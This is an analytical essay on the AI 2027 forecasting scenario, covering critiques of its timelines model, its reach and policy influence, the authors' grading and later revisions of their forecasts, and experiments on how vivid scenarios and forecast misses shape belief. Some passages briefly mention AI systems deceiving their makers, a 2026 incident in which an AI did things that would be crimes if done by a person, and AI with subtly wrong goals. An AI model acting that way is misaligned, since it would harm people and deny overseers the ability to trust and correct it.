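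Titotal also found plain mistakes. A graph the authors had shared did not match the model's typical output, and one of their arguments for acceleration did not support it. Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted both points and paid titotal a $500 bounty. Lifland had already begun to revise the model, partly because of Johnson's comments. The original version gave a median of 2027 or 2028 for the arrival of the superhuman coder, depending on whose assumptions it used, and the revised version gave 2029 or 2030. The revised version still gave a 25 to 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, so the authors maintained that the scenario's date was a serious possibility.

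The charge of false rigour was harder to answer. Titotal did not mind rough models or science fiction, but objected to people treating "shoddy toy models as rigorous research" and using them to promote a short story. Another critic complained that the authors seemed to have tuned the model to match their intuitions.

Kokotajlo's account of how the team chose the date partly confirms this. He set the story in 2027 based on general arguments and a crude early version of the model, and the team developed the full model alongside the story. Flaws in the full model therefore don't refute the choice of 2027, but the charts on the website weren't the original reason for it either, though a casual visitor would probably assume they were. The model did help move Kokotajlo's own median to 2028.

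Lifland conceded that the timelines paper did not state prominently how much it relied on judgement. He was reluctant to add a disclaimer because people outside the forecasting community might then dismiss the paper as useless. His worry was understandable, but readers trust a paper too much if a plain description of its method would make them trust it much less.

The authors' best defence is that they published their model. They called it the least bad one available and said that publishing it let others check their reasoning. Titotal could find the errors because the code was public, whereas the first readers of Sagan's article on nuclear winter had no paper to examine. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, adds that acting on short timelines and being wrong can be embarrassing and "legitimacy-eroding", but that failing to act when they are right could be far worse.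 That is a reason to prepare for short timelines, but it doesn't justify making the evidence for them look stronger than it is.

The technology writer Steve Newman criticized the takeoff paper. The paper estimated that superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research at the normal human pace, but that AI would compress this into roughly one year. Newman put the necessary speed-up at 250-fold and argued that almost every part of the work would have to speed up by that much. If AI made 95% of the work 250 times as fast and left 5% at the old pace, the whole would go only about 19 times as fast, and a hundred years of research would still take more than five years.

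The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by another AI researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. By that stage of the scenario, AI does every research task better than people, so no task would stay at the human pace. Greenblatt accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a serious bottleneck. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a brilliant researcher can learn from a limited number of experiments. This has not been tested for superhuman researchers because none has existed yet.

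### Who read it

The AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo appeared on the *New York Times* technology podcast *Hard Fork* and on conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Lifland said the response was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

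Rodriguez and Cox, of 80,000 Hours, later wrote that millions of people had read AI 2027. That may be true by now, but visiting the website doesn't mean reading all 50 pages, and many people got the story from videos and interviews. Ross Douthat, who hosts the *New York Times* podcast Interesting Times, introduced Kokotajlo as "herald of the apocalypse" and told listeners that, according to the forecast, "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. He kept the "may" but left out the later median dates. A Chinese technology outlet was less careful, announcing the day after the launch that the "Doomsday Timeline is Here" and that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027.

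The scenario also brought people into AI safety. Lifland gave no number, but spoke of "a lot of the people" entering the field because of it, and thought they probably had a clearer idea of the danger than people who had come by other routes. Titotal had seen people base life decisions on the scenario. *The practical value of flawed models* was written by someone who works on AI governance and knew colleagues who had made career choices partly because of short timelines, but none who had relied on *AI 2027* alone.

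Lifland was more disappointed by how other experts responded to AI 2027. The team had offered prizes for alternative scenarios, hoping to start a serious debate about what would happen instead, but he thought few of the responses were very good.

### Did it change policy?

The most powerful known reader of AI 2027 is Vice President JD Vance. According to the newsletter Faster, Please!, he told Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked about pausing AI development, he worried that a pause might only help China. Some supporters of the scenario thought it had failed to persuade him, while others were encouraged that a vice president had discussed a pause at all.

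Vance's unease about AI has not obviously become policy. In June 2026 The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) said it was unclear how his thinking might translate into policy. That September he spoke of "weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI, and Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasted his tone with the administration's support for deregulation and new data centres. The government had not changed course sixteen months later, even if reading *AI 2027* had changed his mind.

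American politicians started to talk about human extinction in 2026, but the timing suggests causes other than *AI 2027*. The scenario had been public for seventeen months when, in September, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned publicly that AI could end humanity. His warning reached more than 100 million accounts on X. Fortune (2026), explaining why it went viral, wrote that the claim had until then been largely absent from the Senate floor, and cited the reactions of Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz as a sign that this had changed.

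A companion article in Fortune (2026) gave several reasons why people were ready to listen. In a recent incident, an AI system had done things that would be crimes if a person did them. Voters were worried about data centres and jobs, and Anthropic's head of alignment had quickly agreed with Coxon about the danger. These are a journalist's impressions, but they fit the dates much better than a delayed reaction to the scenario does.

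*AI 2027* may still have helped in a way that is hard to detect. Someone who had read about AIs deceiving their makers might have taken the 2026 incident more seriously than someone who hadn't. Evidence for this could come from officials who cited the scenario when explaining a decision, or from a survey that compared readers with similar people who had not read it. Vance's interview is evidence that the scenario received attention, much as the congressional hearings were for nuclear winter.

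Any influence *AI 2027* had could also have been counterproductive. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned that AGI was close wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead. A story about a race with China could lead an official who cares more about winning than about safety to push for faster AI development, though nobody has shown that *AI 2027* did this.

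The authors did not expect the public to respond to warnings alone. They predicted that in 2027, even with AI that could hack by itself, only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's poll. In their scenario, the figure does not reach 20% until October 2027, after the leak to the *New York Times*.

### The Citrini scenario

A scenario published in February 2026 had a more measurable effect, although it was clearly labelled as a scenario. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, posted "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on a Sunday. Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026) describes it as a fictional memo from June 2028, when AI has replaced so many office workers that unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%. The preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*,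 calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1%. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* blamed the post, while Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said only that it may have been a partial cause. President Trump had also just raised tariffs, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). But Citrini had singled out food delivery and credit card companies, and The Edge Singapore reported that DoorDash and American Express each fell by at least 6%, which tariffs don't explain well. Investors may still have heeded the label, since anyone who raised their estimate of the chance of a 38% crash by just three percentage points would have had reason to pay about 1% less for shares. The trading firm Citadel Securities did ignore the label, because its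 rebuttal mocked the idea that anyone could infer the future of jobs "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario, although Citrini had claimed no such certainty.

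## AI 2027 graded and revised, 2025–2026

*AI 2027* gave figures for 2025 as well as 2027, so its authors could begin grading it in February 2026. They found that events were moving more slowly than the scenario had predicted. By then they had also moved their own forecasts later, which newspapers reported as a delay. In April they started moving the forecasts earlier again, and by November they expected AI to take over AI research in 2027.

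### How the authors scored 2025

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* measured the pace of progress, meaning the speed of real events as a fraction of their speed in the scenario. At a pace of 50%, the world takes two years to cover one year of the scenario. The paper estimated a pace for each of 15 numerical predictions, grouped the predictions into categories and combined the categories. Different ways of combining them gave an overall pace of 58 to 66%, which the paper summarized as roughly 65%.

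The simple average of the 15 predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. The authors preferred their lower figure of 65% because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they consider less central to tracking progress. Their choice made the forecast look less accurate, but the three figures vary too widely to treat 65% as a precise measurement.

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
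|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Length of coding tasks AI can complete | Rapid growth | 66% or 104% of the predicted pace |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Steady growth | 17% of the predicted pace |
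| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

The coding-task prediction has two scores because of the mistaken graph that titotal had criticised. Progress was slightly faster than in a typical run of the model but only two-thirds as fast as the graph showed. The authors can reasonably say the model was right, but readers saw the graph.

The score for research speed-up matters most, because the story's explosion in AI abilities depends on AI accelerating its own development. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% average concealed this low score. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had mainly changed their minds about the starting point. To use invented figures, suppose they had thought that AI made research 1.2 times as fast in April 2025 and would make it 1.4 times as fast a year later, but then decided the true figures were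 1.05 and 1.23. The speed-up grew by 0.18, almost the 0.2 they predicted, but measured from the old starting point it grew by only 0.03, or 15% of the predicted pace. Their explanation is sound, but it also means they had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers when they wrote the story.

The AI 2027 team judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace. As predicted, AI agents appeared and struggled to find many users at first. But AI 2027 put its top company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the team estimated the real gap between the top American companies at two months at most.

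### From 65% to a date

The story in AI 2027 starts in April 2025. Its takeoff, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, lasts from the start of 2027 to the end, or from 1.75 to 2.75 years into the story. At the observed pace, which was 0.65 times the scenario's, those points would come after 2.7 and 4.2 years, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

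This calculation assumes one pace for the whole story. A reader of Second Thoughts rightly objected that *AI 2027* is two stories, a fairly normal one until early 2027 and then a huge discontinuity, and that the first does not imply the second. Good scores for 2025 are evidence that the authors understand ordinary AI progress, but only weak evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. The pace could also rise sharply if AI began to speed up research.

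The authors graded their own predictions, and their figure for the research speed-up was partly a guess. They published a spreadsheet of their predictions and scores, so others can check the rest. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, scored the forecast higher than they did. It put progress about one month behind the scenario after roughly six months, or over 80% of the predicted pace, and found that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September. The August finding was too generous, because the best SWE-bench score was about 81% at the end of the year, still below the forecast.

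In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimated pace to 70–90%, or about 75%, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At that pace, coding would be automated in mid-2027. Some of the rise may come from their dropping the old benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss. But they also dropped some computing predictions, which probably lowered the estimate.

The AI 2027 team called its forecast of rising public concern about AI its biggest error, because the Gallup poll it had used showed no increase. It also judged the scenario's mid-2026 section largely wrong. In that section, China merges its AI projects into one national effort, but there was no sign of this. The scenario was closer on China's best models, which were about seven months behind rather than the predicted six.

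### Later, then earlier

The table gives the forecasts of Kokotajlo and Lifland. AGI here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI company reaches the Automated Coder milestone when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs, and the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

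| Date of forecast | Milestone and statistic | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI, median | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | AGI, median | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI, median | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI, median | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI, median | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder, median | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
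| April 2026 | Automated Coder, median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, median | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, median | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, year of likely arrival | 2027 | 2027 |

In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast later because the team had corrected errors in its timelines model and a METR experiment had found that programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, explained why the forecasts had since moved earlier. Kokotajlo now estimated that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. He was also so impressed by Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 that he reduced the task length required for an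 Automated Coder from three years to one. That change removed about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate, so a substantial part of his revision came from a judgement about one model.

Since August the forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The authors had not made this clear before, and some had been assuming it while their published material implied the opposite. Stating the assumption is an improvement, but it makes the newer dates harder to compare with the older ones.

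### The "delay" in the newspapers

In January 2026 the *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The *Independent*, the *Daily Mirror*, *Inc.* and the *Washington Post* published similar stories. The outlets were right that the forecasts had moved later, but AI Futures Project listed several errors in how they measured the change.

All of them except *Inc.* compared the mode from April 2025 with what the team's new model gave when every input was set to its median. The *Post* also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. His median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, so the real delay was about two and a half years. Measuring from his old mode, 2027, adds another year.

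The same four newspapers attributed the new model's default forecast to Kokotajlo, but that forecast used Lifland's settings. Lifland's median forecast for AGI that January was four years later than Kokotajlo's, so the mix-up probably made the delay look bigger. *Inc.* reported that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity in 2027. In the story, this happens in 2030, and only in one of the two endings.

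The authors deserve some of the blame. They admitted that they had not prominently displayed their old medians or their new mode. Their website stated whose settings it showed, but few visitors would expect a forecast from Kokotajlo's organisation to be someone else's. They changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings after the articles appeared.

### How people used the slower progress

Doubts about fast timelines had grown in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many people found it disappointing. Ryan Greenblatt, who had defended the takeoff paper, lengthened his timelines in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He thought automating all AI research before 2028 would now probably require a large breakthrough, but he also saw a reasonable case that the year's steady progress made automation by 2033 more likely.

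David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, wrote on X in August 2025 that the doomers had been wrong, because no leading model was improving itself and leaving its rivals behind. *AI 2027* had not predicted a runaway model for 2025, so the absence of one was very weak evidence against its scenario. Sacks's point about rivals was stronger, since the race was closer than *AI 2027* had predicted.

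One sceptic published *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) out of worry that they would otherwise gloat in December 2027 without having made a prediction. It forecasts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and will not have fully automated AI research. The first forecast was already in doubt by November 2026.

### The METR estimate

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that it was. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR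 guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put this acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027* and named METR's work as the biggest single reason for their new forecast. Lifland's revision was especially large. In August he had not expected even an Automated Coder until 2030, but less than three months later he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

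They supported the new date in two ways. Simple extrapolations of recent trends put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, and the median of those runs was February 2027. The extrapolations are the better evidence, because the matching runs were very unlikely under the model and the forecasters had not worked out why the model was wrong.

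The estimate is also shaky. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the growth since, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If 1.4 is right and AI's share is still 80%, AI is speeding up progress by only about 1.3 times, the top of the range that Greenblatt had expected for the year. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which research often lacks.

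Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and that its conclusions depended on it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, though METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work.

If the doubling is real, it implies an even larger speed-up in researchers' labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast to account for the doubling. Better algorithms in turn depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that the figure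 for labour is now about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

### Reactions in November 2026

Some people publicly changed their minds. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, written for a government technology magazine, Croxton (2026) reported that experts now thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was less impressed by these revisions. He pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times, and that anyone making a big revision now had probably missed earlier evidence. But it was reasonable to wait for an outside assessment, which should count for more than a company's claims about its own product.

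Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also thought that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little under 50%, while the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. The disagreement was small, but readers couldn't tell that from the headlines. The project titled its update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", although in the text it wrote "likely" and gave only a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. After the trouble over the title of *AI 2027*, the project had again chosen a title that overstated its confidence.

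The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel stated Kokotajlo's forecast more firmly than Kokotajlo did. In the introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". In the conversation, Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not" in 2027 and might come in 2028 or 2029. His opponent, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI would set off a runaway acceleration in AI research within three years, and his median for full automation was 2040.

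### The forecasters who expected less

The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed its own estimates to the *AI 2027* timelines paper. Its median for the superhuman coder was 2032, because it expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts drifted towards that date during 2025, then moved away from it in early 2026. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), FutureSearch brought its median forward by only one year, to 2031, but acknowledged that much of a story it had found "farfetched" now looked close to reality.

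Some of the parallels FutureSearch draws between the scenario and real events are strong. *AI 2027* said that training AI to code would also make it a good hacker, and Anthropic found this to be true of its model Mythos. A looser parallel concerns the story's AI company, which sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this to the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic, which is a different kind of event with a different cause.

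Most other forecasters also expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts by several groups and himself in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd judged *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts.

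| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

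Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so this conclusion suits him, but he also reported his own misses. A survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter, had more mixed results. Epoch AI, a research group, found that their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on the fifth, SWE-bench. Respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern about AI threefold. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than the rest.

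### Does being too slow cost as much?

Forecasters should usually lose far more credibility when an event they considered very unlikely happens than when an event they gave a 20% chance does not. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. He accepts that this seems to have happened in September 2026, with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. A reader who had equal trust in Todd and a rival who said 50% should now place only about 12% of that trust in Todd on this question.

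Forecasters who underestimated the pace of AI progress seem to lose little credibility. Ajeya Cotra's older forecast, which Kokotajlo relied on in 2021, put algorithmic improvement at 30% a year, which was far too slow. Cotra still came third among the 421 people in Epoch's survey, and other forecasters still take Cotra's analysis seriously. The 2054 estimate was the median from more than a thousand researchers, so it embarrassed nobody in particular. It also had no story attached that newspapers could easily mock. Admitting the error can even help, since saying "I was seriously wrong" makes a new warning sound more sincere.

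This is an impression from a few cases, and nobody has measured it. *AI 2027* and its updates have now been wrong in both directions, so they would make a good test. The January 2026 update, which gave later dates, brought headlines about a delay. It is too early to say whether people will remember that the August model was much too slow.

### What is still open in December 2026

In February the AI 2027 authors guessed that at the end of 2026 it would still be hard to be very confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027, and they were right. METR studied only one company, and most of METR's best evidence is secret. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within a year, but it could not rule one out.

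A miss in 2027 would now damage the authors' credibility more than it would have under the original scenario. They previously considered 2027 the single most likely year for a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive, but now think it more likely than not to arrive that year. Suppose they give it a 55% chance and a rival gives it 10%. A reader who initially believed both forecasts equally should end with 33% belief in the authors' forecast if it does not arrive, and 85% if it does. This assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, although the authors are urging companies and governments to do so.

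## What experiments show about vivid detail, misses, revisions and stated uncertainty

The cases described so far suggest that a vivid story can make a future seem more likely than it is, and that people can lose trust in a forecaster after a famous miss, but none of these cases has a comparison group. Experiments can include one by giving some people a detailed forecast and others a plain one, then comparing their answers. However, most of these experiments last a single session, and they use forecasts of next week's deaths or next quarter's inflation rather than the long-term future of civilisation.

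### Why a longer story can seem likelier

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the second group's average estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first group.

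People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, but gave the same fall plus a dramatic rise in oil prices a 0.36% chance. Among 245 Canadian students, the average estimate was 2.2% for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% for a flood of that size caused by an earthquake in California.

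Extra detail makes a scenario seem more probable mainly when it helps to explain the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey. 58% wrongly judged it more probable that he had had one or more heart attacks and was over 55 than that he had had one or more heart attacks. In a second group, where the age belonged to a different man, only 29% made this mistake. Tversky and Kahneman think people first judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher figure then raises their estimate for the two together.

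Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students thought it more likely that a suspect had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee for any reason. Such additions have the most effect when they explain the event well, seem fairly likely in themselves and would not have occurred to the reader. Scenario writers look for details like these, so a better story may well lead readers to overestimate its likelihood by more.

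A commenter under Eliezer Yudkowsky's post on the conjunction fallacy defended the Istanbul forecasters. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, and the version that mentioned an invasion of Poland gave a possible cause that the other group may not have considered. Suppose a forecaster gives a suspension a 0.14% chance, then realises that an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a suspension 30% of the time. The chance of a suspension should now be about 0.44%, and the chance of both events 0.3%. Both figures are well above 0.14%, but neither breaks a rule of probability. This is a good defence of the forecasters, but it does not apply to the students who compared both statements about Mr F. and still chose the longer one.

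When a scenario shows a new way an outcome could happen, readers may be right to raise their estimate of that outcome. They may also wrongly judge that particular way to be likelier than the outcome itself.

The wording of the question also matters. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a long-standing critic of this research, argued that such errors can disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Asking for percentages is not enough, since 65% of 147 students still gave a higher percentage for men who were both over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. A story about one future is also harder to express as a frequency than a health survey is.

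Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people tend to overrate a plan's chance of success when each step is likely, even if failure is just as probable. A series of likely steps makes a good story, whereas failure can come about in many ways that are each unlikely. This bias is probably the more important one for long scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which follows a series of likely steps and leaves out individually unlikely shocks.

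These experiments don't measure how much a 50-page scenario misleads its readers. They added one or two details to events that most people thought very unlikely, and the threefold error they found at 0.14% couldn't occur at 50%, because probabilities can't exceed 100%. But expertise seems to offer little protection, since the Istanbul forecasters made this error despite knowing far more about scenarios than most newspaper readers do.

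### Imagining an outcome, and reading stories beside numbers

Just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), he reported that people then thought the result they had imagined was more likely.

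The effect can reverse when the event is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked people to imagine catching an unfamiliar illness. Imagining familiar symptoms such as headaches made people think they were more likely to catch it, but imagining obscure ones such as an inflamed liver made them think they were less likely to. Similarly, an AI scenario might make robot factories, which readers can picture, seem more probable without doing as much for an AI with subtly wrong goals.

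A story still affects readers when a probability is printed next to it. *The Influence of Narrative v. Statistical Information on Perceiving Vaccination Risks* (Betsch, Ulshöfer and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which people read an online forum about a vaccine. The forum stated that either 20% or 40% of patients had side effects, and either two or four of its ten personal stories described side effects. The number of stories describing side effects influenced judgements of the risk more than the statistic did. Emotional stories had a greater effect, but richly detailed ones did not, so vividness may depend more on feeling and explanation than on detail.

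That experiment probably exaggerates the problem for scenarios. Readers have some reason to count ten patients' stories about a vaccine, because the stories are a small sample of real evidence, but they have no such reason to count a fictional account of 2027. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think that a percentage on the front page would undo the impression left by the next 50 pages.

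### How recent errors affect a forecaster's credibility

Central banks publish inflation forecasts every few months and want people to believe them, so their forecasts are convenient for studying the effects of misses. In an experiment in *Building Central Bank Credibility* (McMahon and Rholes, 2024), Americans recruited online saw three years of a fictional bank's quarterly forecasts next to actual inflation. They forecast inflation for the next quarter, saw the bank's forecast, and could then revise their own. They earned more for accurate forecasts.

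Credibility here means how far a participant moved towards the bank's forecast. Someone who forecasts 2%, sees the bank's forecast of 4% and changes to 3% has moved halfway. The ideal distance depends on the precision of each forecast, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. If the participant's precision is *α* and the bank's is *β*, the participant should move *β*/(*α* + *β*) of the way. When the bank's errors are typically half the size of the participant's, its precision is four times as high and the participant should move 80% of the way, compared with 20% when the bank's errors are typically twice the size.

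Real participants reacted much less to the bank's accuracy than this. The researchers randomly assigned 528 people to see one of five accuracy records, ranging from great to terrible. Credibility fell as the record got worse, but the drop from a good record to a terrible one was not statistically significant. Participants also gave very accurate banks much less credit than those banks deserved.

The timing of the errors had a stronger effect. Another 516 participants each saw three banks that were equally accurate on average. One had improved after large early errors, one had become worse, and one had been consistently bad. People trusted the improving bank more than the formula recommends and the worsening bank less, and the shortfall was about five times as large as the excess. The result was similar when the direction of the errors changed and when people forecast inflation over three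 years. A forecaster who misses just before issuing a warning will therefore probably lose more trust than one who missed years earlier, even if their records are equally good.

McMahon and Rholes found some support for this outside the laboratory. British government bond prices responded more strongly to the Bank of England's announcements when its recent forecasts had been accurate. The traders were professionals risking their own or their clients' money, so the effect does not seem to depend on the laboratory setting.

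Another 679 people read a short statement next to the forecast of a bank whose recent record was poor. Repeating the forecast in words raised its credibility. Saying that the bank had done better than similar institutions raised it further, but saying that it had done worse cancelled the gain. Whether the bank blamed an outside shock or its own mistakes made no difference. Ehrlich's refusal to admit his mistakes may therefore have gained him nothing, although a central bank explaining an inflation error faces much less anger than he did.

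A bank that makes twelve similar forecasts also gives people a record to judge, whereas a famous scenario is more like one large forecast, often from someone the reader had never heard of. Most readers earn nothing by working out how much to trust it. The result about timing is the most likely to apply to scenarios too, because people who ignore most of a record in front of them are unlikely to look up an old one.

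### False alarms and missed events

The cry-wolf effect is a fall in people's response to warnings after false alarms. Tornado warnings in the United States are a good test of it because about three-quarters of them are false alarms. This rate can be reasonable. If a warning sends people to the basement for half an hour and a missed tornado can kill them, forecasters should warn even when the chance of a tornado is well below 50%.

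The strongest evidence for the effect comes from tornado deaths and injuries. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas with higher recent false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32% higher. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for differences between places and storms, but areas with many false alarms could still differ in ways they did not measure.

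Survey findings differ on whether people ignore tornado warnings after false alarms. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, although their impressions of how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern states and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to take shelter.

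The difference may be partly due to self-reported behavior, which the casualty figures don't rely on. A cry-wolf effect probably exists but is far too weak to make people ignore warnings altogether, since a service that is wrong three times out of four still has an audience.

In a laboratory study, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, which was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice, but they made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast led people to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

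Missing a real event also reduces trust. Ripberger and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, surveyed people in a tornado-prone region. Those who thought the warning system produced more false alarms or missed more tornadoes trusted the National Weather Service less and were less inclined to act on a hypothetical warning. Forecasters who underestimated AI progress seem to have lost less trust, perhaps because no single agency was to blame.

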